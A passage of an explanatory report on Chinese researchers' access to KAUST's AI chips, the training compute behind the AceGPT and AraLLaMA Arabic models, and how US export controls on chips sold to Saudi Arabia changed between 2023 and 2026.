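AraLLaMA needed about 28 times as much computing as the two AceGPT models. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 2,368 Huawei Ascend 910A processors rather than Nvidia chips. Training took 7 days for the 7B model and 11 days for the 13B model. The chip count is unlikely to be a misprint, because it fits the paper's other settings. Eight chips held each copy of the model, which makes 296 copies, and the batch of 4,736 pieces of text divides into exactly 16 per copy.

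The Huawei chips were not very efficient, each doing about an eighth of the work of an A100. To finish in those times, the cluster must have done between 3.3 and 3.9 × 10^16 operations a second, about as many as 270 to 320 A100s running at 40% of their rated speed. KAUST's A100s could have trained both AraLLaMA models in about four weeks, so even this much larger project did not require the new supercomputer.

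Zhu and colleagues don't name the owner of these chips either. The laboratory page that describes Ibex and Shaheen III lists no Huawei chips in either machine, and a cluster of this size was more likely to be in China, Huawei's home market. Using it would also fit the Shenzhen institute's stated aim of helping to adapt Chinese hardware to the Middle East. If the cluster was in China, this joint project with KAUST got its computing power from China, the opposite of what American officials feared. It would also mean the partnership could continue without US chips, though with much less efficient ones.

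The papers describe only the team's training runs, so they can't show who else used KAUST's machines or what Chinese researchers at the university did in other projects.

### Diversion, remote access and use on campus

Articles about Chinese access to Gulf chips often conflate three possibilities. Someone could move the chips to China (diversion), a researcher in China could use them over a network (remote access), or a Chinese student or employee could use them at KAUST. The evidence and the possible safeguards differ for each.

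The US feared that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE could resell chips to China, according to The Decoder's *China's potential backdoors to Nvidia AI chips raises the stakes*, which cites The Guardian. Neither Financial Times article alleges that KAUST did this or planned to. Reselling chips from Shaheen III unnoticed would also be hard, because it is a single liquid-cooled machine that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, built and helps to run. KAUST promised to limit physical access to administrators and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which is a sensible protection against diversion.

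That promise does much less to limit remote access, because people can use a supercomputer without touching it or changing its system software. According to the guide to Shaheen II, users log in over a network with a username, and software then schedules their jobs. The important questions are therefore who gets an account and what they run. KAUST's reply addressed these only with a general statement about "strict, internationally compliant controls", which it did not describe.

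AceGPT might have involved remote access. If Shenzhen researchers ran the pre-training, as they did for version 2, and the A100s were in Ibex, the researchers probably logged in from China. Nobody has published evidence of this, and it would have involved chips KAUST already owned, not the ones on order. The statement about Shaheen II didn't settle the question, as a clear statement about Ibex would have. Saudi chip deals have since included explicit conditions on remote access. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* reports that the Saudi company Humain agreed not to let anyone train advanced Chinese models on its chips as part of a deal for US export licences.

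The evidence is strongest for use on campus. KAUST had so many students and postdoctoral researchers from mainland China that it would be strange if none of them used its computers. The staff member who spoke anonymously in October about interns testing AI chips gave direct testimony that some Chinese students did. This use was not secret or necessarily improper, since a university buys computers for its students and staff.

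In April 2024 the New York Times reported that American officials were worried about a smaller group: students and professors from Chinese universities with military links, who they feared would use KAUST to get around US sanctions. In *Saudis Betting Big on A.I.*, a shortened version of that article, Satariano and Mozur (2024) wrote that the new supercomputer was a particular concern and that a US review was holding up the chip order. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led KAUST's AI programme, told them that no other university would have anything similar. He was promoting KAUST, but his remark also explains why US officials cared who would use the machine.

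The full article, which The Ghanaian Times reposted as *'To the Future'*, gives the only count of this group. The New York Times found more than a dozen students and staff at KAUST from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven Chinese universities with military links. The first Trump administration had barred these universities' students from entering the US, out of concern that they could take sensitive technology back to China's military. The newspaper's review does not show that the people at KAUST did military work there or used restricted chips, and they can't have used the new chips, which had not arrived. The officials were describing a future risk, and the article includes no comments from them about AceGPT.

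By April 2024, good evidence supported part of what KAUST's staff had feared six months earlier. The chips were delayed, and US officials were worried about the university's Chinese recruits and research partnerships. But the reporting does not show that AceGPT contributed to the delay, and the concern about military-linked universities would have existed without the model.

### How later articles changed the story

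Later coverage has sometimes presented these fears as facts, for example by claiming that Chinese researchers still use KAUST's systems. The original reporting was more cautious. The two Financial Times articles describe Chinese staff at KAUST and their colleagues' worries, and the New York Times describes what some people in Washington thought might happen once the supercomputer was ready. None of these articles reports that anyone in China used KAUST's restricted chips.

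Some of the changes are small but important. *Building an AI Oasis*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the US government "blocked" KAUST's purchase because the chips might help researchers associated with the Chinese military. But The New York Times had reported a delay for a licence review, and KAUST eventually got its chips. The Decoder, again citing The Guardian, mentions the "strong presence" of Chinese researchers at KAUST directly after the fear that Gulf states might resell chips to China. Both statements may be true, but a reader could easily take the researchers' presence as evidence of resale.

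Stronger evidence of Chinese access to Saudi computing involves the state oil company, Aramco. Tech Report's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ambitions Sandwiched Between US and China* questions assurances from Humain and another Saudi company, DataVolt, that Chinese firms won't use their data centres. It notes that Aramco offered its own data centres to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in February 2025. That was an open commercial arrangement with no connection to KAUST or AceGPT.

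## What did the US do, and how did KAUST and Saudi Arabia respond?

Between 2023 and 2026 the US required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia but never banned them. KAUST got its chips at least a year late, and the state company Humain later got approval for far more. Until November 2026, US rules covered who bought the chips and where they went, but barely restricted remote use.

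### How Saudi Arabia came under the rules

Nvidia named no countries when it disclosed the extra licence requirement in August 2023, so KAUST could not tell from the disclosure whether the requirement applied to its supercomputer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, settled the question two months later with a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule extended chip licensing requirements, which had covered China and Macau, to all countries in three of the bureau's lists: D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). It exempted countries also in groups A:5 or A:6, which are mostly close US partners. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

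The licence requirement applied to Saudi Arabia because the country was in group D:4, which covers missile technology. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) lists it there and in D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons. The bureau's current *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* still lists it in two D groups and in neither A:5 nor A:6. The university therefore needed a licence for a supercomputer because of a missile classification at least twelve years old, not because of its Chinese partners.

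The bureau's policy was lenient on paper, with a presumption of approval for countries outside D:5 and Macau, except for buyers with a headquarters or parent company in China. As a Saudi institution, KAUST qualified for the presumption regardless of how many Chinese students it had. But a presumption of approval sets no deadline, and officials can still attach conditions. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors about licences for some chips and advance notice for others, for shipments to China and some Middle East countries.

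### When Shaheen III's chips arrived

KAUST had expected the Nvidia chips for Shaheen III in 2024, a year after the machine's ordinary processors, according to *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East* (Lee, 2023). The same slides list 704 nodes with four Grace Hoppers each, so the "700 Grace Hoppers" in the August 2023 press reports were almost certainly nodes, not single chips.

The ordinary processors came on time. Hewlett Packard Enterprise transferred ownership of the AI chips to KAUST in October 2025. KAUST said the transfer complied fully with the conditions of the bureau's export licence, and that users would get access from early 2026. The delay was therefore between one and two years. The chips must have reached Thuwal some time before October, since a buyer accepts a supercomputer only after the supplier has installed and tested it. KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer* lists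 the new part's score on the standard speed test as 122.8 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 35.6 quadrillion for the older part.

KAUST's announcement mentions the licence conditions without listing them, but its rules for users give some idea of what it has to enforce. A policy from KAUST (2024) covers staff, students, visitors, collaborators and partners who use its machines. Users of Ibex, the older cluster, may do any research that export rules and licence conditions allow. KAUST's guide to the new chips restricts access for anyone travelling in a D:5 country, a group that includes China, so a Chinese doctoral student who can use the chips in Thuwal may lose access on a visit home. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* requires any professor or student who wants to buy a powerful chip to seek approval.

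These measures are much more specific than the "strict, internationally compliant controls" that KAUST cited in 2023. The travel restriction matters most for a project like AceGPT, because it affects collaborators who log in from Shenzhen.

### Saudi promises and Chinese business

While KAUST waited, Saudi officials and executives began saying publicly that they would side with the US over China if necessary. Edward Byrne, an Australian neuroscientist who had led King's College London, became KAUST's president-designate in 2024. Within about a month he signalled that the university would put US technology first and cut its ties with China if they endangered its supply of American chips, GZERO Media reported. In May 2024 the chief executive of Alat, an investment company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, had said that Alat would divest from China if it had to choose.

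Both statements were conditional, and neither announced a break. Both men also had something to gain. Saudi Arabia wanted many more chips than KAUST's. Its data and AI authority had just announced a deal for 5,000 Nvidia chips to develop an Arabic language model, and that deal also needed US approval. KAUST's chips came about a year after Byrne spoke, but the timing alone doesn't show that he helped to release them.

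Other Saudi organisations kept working with Chinese companies. Aramco's offer to DeepSeek came after both statements, and Semafor later reported that Chinese technology firms were deepening their ties in the kingdom. Saudi bodies seem to have been pragmatic, giving assurances where a chip order depended on them and otherwise doing business with both the US and China.

### The diffusion rule and the Humain approvals

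In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that varied by country tier, and also controlled the weights (learned parameters) of some closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

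They never had to, because in May the Trump administration announced, after protests from industry and US partners, that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied. The episode changed little for KAUST, which had needed a licence before the diffusion rule and, as the licence conditions on the October 2025 handover show, still needed one afterwards.

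The administration preferred to make deals with particular governments and companies. On 19 November 2025, while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) does not make clear whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share them. If Humain could buy 35,000, that would be only about 6% of the 600,000 chips it had said earlier that day it planned to buy. It would still be more than twelve times the number in Shaheen III, and the GB300 is much newer than the chips in that machine.

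The best-known condition, reported by Semafor, is that nobody may train advanced Chinese models on Humain's chips. It matters because Humain sells computing to others. By August 2026 it was running chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced a further plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts are for a US customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. If that customer takes up its share, most of the new capacity will serve an American company.

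The UAE got better terms than Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the US took the UAE off the missile and chemical weapons lists and moved it into group A:5, according to the Federal Register (2026). UAE government agencies and approved companies no longer need a licence for advanced chips. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so the US government must still approve each licence for a Saudi buyer.

### A shipped chip, a remote user and a student on campus

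US export law grew up around goods that cross borders, and it treats the three ways of using a chip very differently.

Shipping is the simplest case. Sending an advanced chip to Saudi Arabia requires a licence, and so does sending it on from there to China. Diverting chips to China without a licence was therefore already illegal, but it is hard to detect.

US export rules largely did not restrict remote use of chips. In January 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shenzhen that could not buy a chip could still rent one in another country, unless the licence for that chip forbade it. If the Shenzhen researchers did train AceGPT on KAUST's A100s over a network,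 they probably broke no general US rule. The bureau now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements of this kind, but Morrison Foerster calls that view contestable.

A different doctrine applies to Chinese citizens who work at KAUST. US law can treat giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the building. This is called a deemed export, or a deemed re-export when it happens outside the US. But running a program on a chip doesn't teach a student how to make the chip or give them its maker's source code, so ordinary use on campus depends mostly on the licence conditions and the university's own rules.

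### What the November 2026 rule changed

The bureau closed much of the remote-access gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to an organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so it applies to Humain and KAUST, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it more narrowly as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

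The duty continues after the sale, so if a Saudi data centre buys chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next.

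"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either at one data centre or across linked ones. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16) with 16-bit numbers, and an H100, or the equivalent chip in a Grace Hopper, scores about 15,800. A Chinese customer could therefore use around 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s before the data centre needed a licence.

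| Chips | Approximate TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AceGPT's 24 A100s | 120,000 | 1% |
| Ibex's 248 A100s | 1.2 million | 10% |
| Shaheen III's 2,800 Grace Hoppers | 44 million | 370% |

The rule would not have stopped AceGPT or AraLLaMA, even if the Shenzhen team had done all the training remotely on KAUST's machines. With 2,400 A100s, just under the threshold, the team could have trained both AraLLaMA models in a little over two days. The bureau is targeting companies that train the largest models, and a research partnership of this size falls far below its limit. KAUST would have to apply only if a Shenzhen partner needed more than a quarter of Shaheen III.

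The rule also doesn't change the position of Chinese students and staff at KAUST, because it depends on where an organisation is headquartered, not on a user's nationality. In 2024, US officials raised concerns about people from military-linked universities working on the new supercomputer. Those concerns still have to be addressed through licence conditions and KAUST's own checks.

The effect on Saudi companies depends on the customer. If DeepSeek rented a large number of advanced American chips from Aramco, the arrangement would now need a licence. The requirement would probably not apply if Aramco downloaded DeepSeek's open model and ran it for Saudi customers, because DeepSeek would get no computing power. Humain's reported promise is stricter than the rule in one respect, because it has no size threshold and forbids all training of advanced Chinese models.

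The bureau also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. Saudi Arabia isn't among the five, but chips going there already needed a licence. The bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, he had come under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, the practice the new rule restricts. The affair probably added urgency, but Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited",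 so the bureau must have been planning it well before the resignation. The reported suspicions concern Southeast Asia, not Saudi Arabia.

### Would refusing chips help or hurt?

American critics of the Gulf deals argue that controls on chip shipments achieve little if China can rent access to chips it cannot buy. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. The House passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. The November rule partly meets this demand, but it relies on sellers and data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners. These checks might miss a Chinese company that rents through a shell company in another country.

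Supporters of sales reply that buyers the US refuses will go to China. This argument predates the Gulf deals. In comments on the first chip controls of 2022, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The bureau answered that it shared the concern about controls that put US products at a disadvantage. It still describes the spread of American technology abroad as a goal in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for a rule that restricts that spread.

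KAUST's history only modestly supports this argument. A Saudi–Chinese team trained AraLLaMA on Huawei chips, so it had an alternative, but those chips were far less efficient, and KAUST kept its Nvidia order through a long delay. Byrne and Alat's chief executive both said they would pick the US if they had to choose. In 2024, at least, the threat of a Saudi turn to Chinese suppliers was weak, and the US could attach strict conditions without losing the customer, though better Chinese chips would change that.

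The US now sells many chips to China directly, which weakens the case for fearing a back door. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review of sales to China. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its US sales, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the US then approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. That is more than 300 times the number in Shaheen III. A congressional committee's report highlighted four Chinese companies, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing.

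China still can't buy the most advanced chips, so Chinese companies have a reason to look for them elsewhere. This makes the back-door argument strongest for new chips such as Humain's GB300s and much weaker for older ones like KAUST's. The argument also helps explain why the US attached a condition about Chinese models to Humain's approval.

Gulf governments now worry that the turmoil at Nvidia will make Washington slower to approve further exports. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts, probably with more checks on how customers use the chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute also expected the deals to survive, because they rest on agreements between governments.
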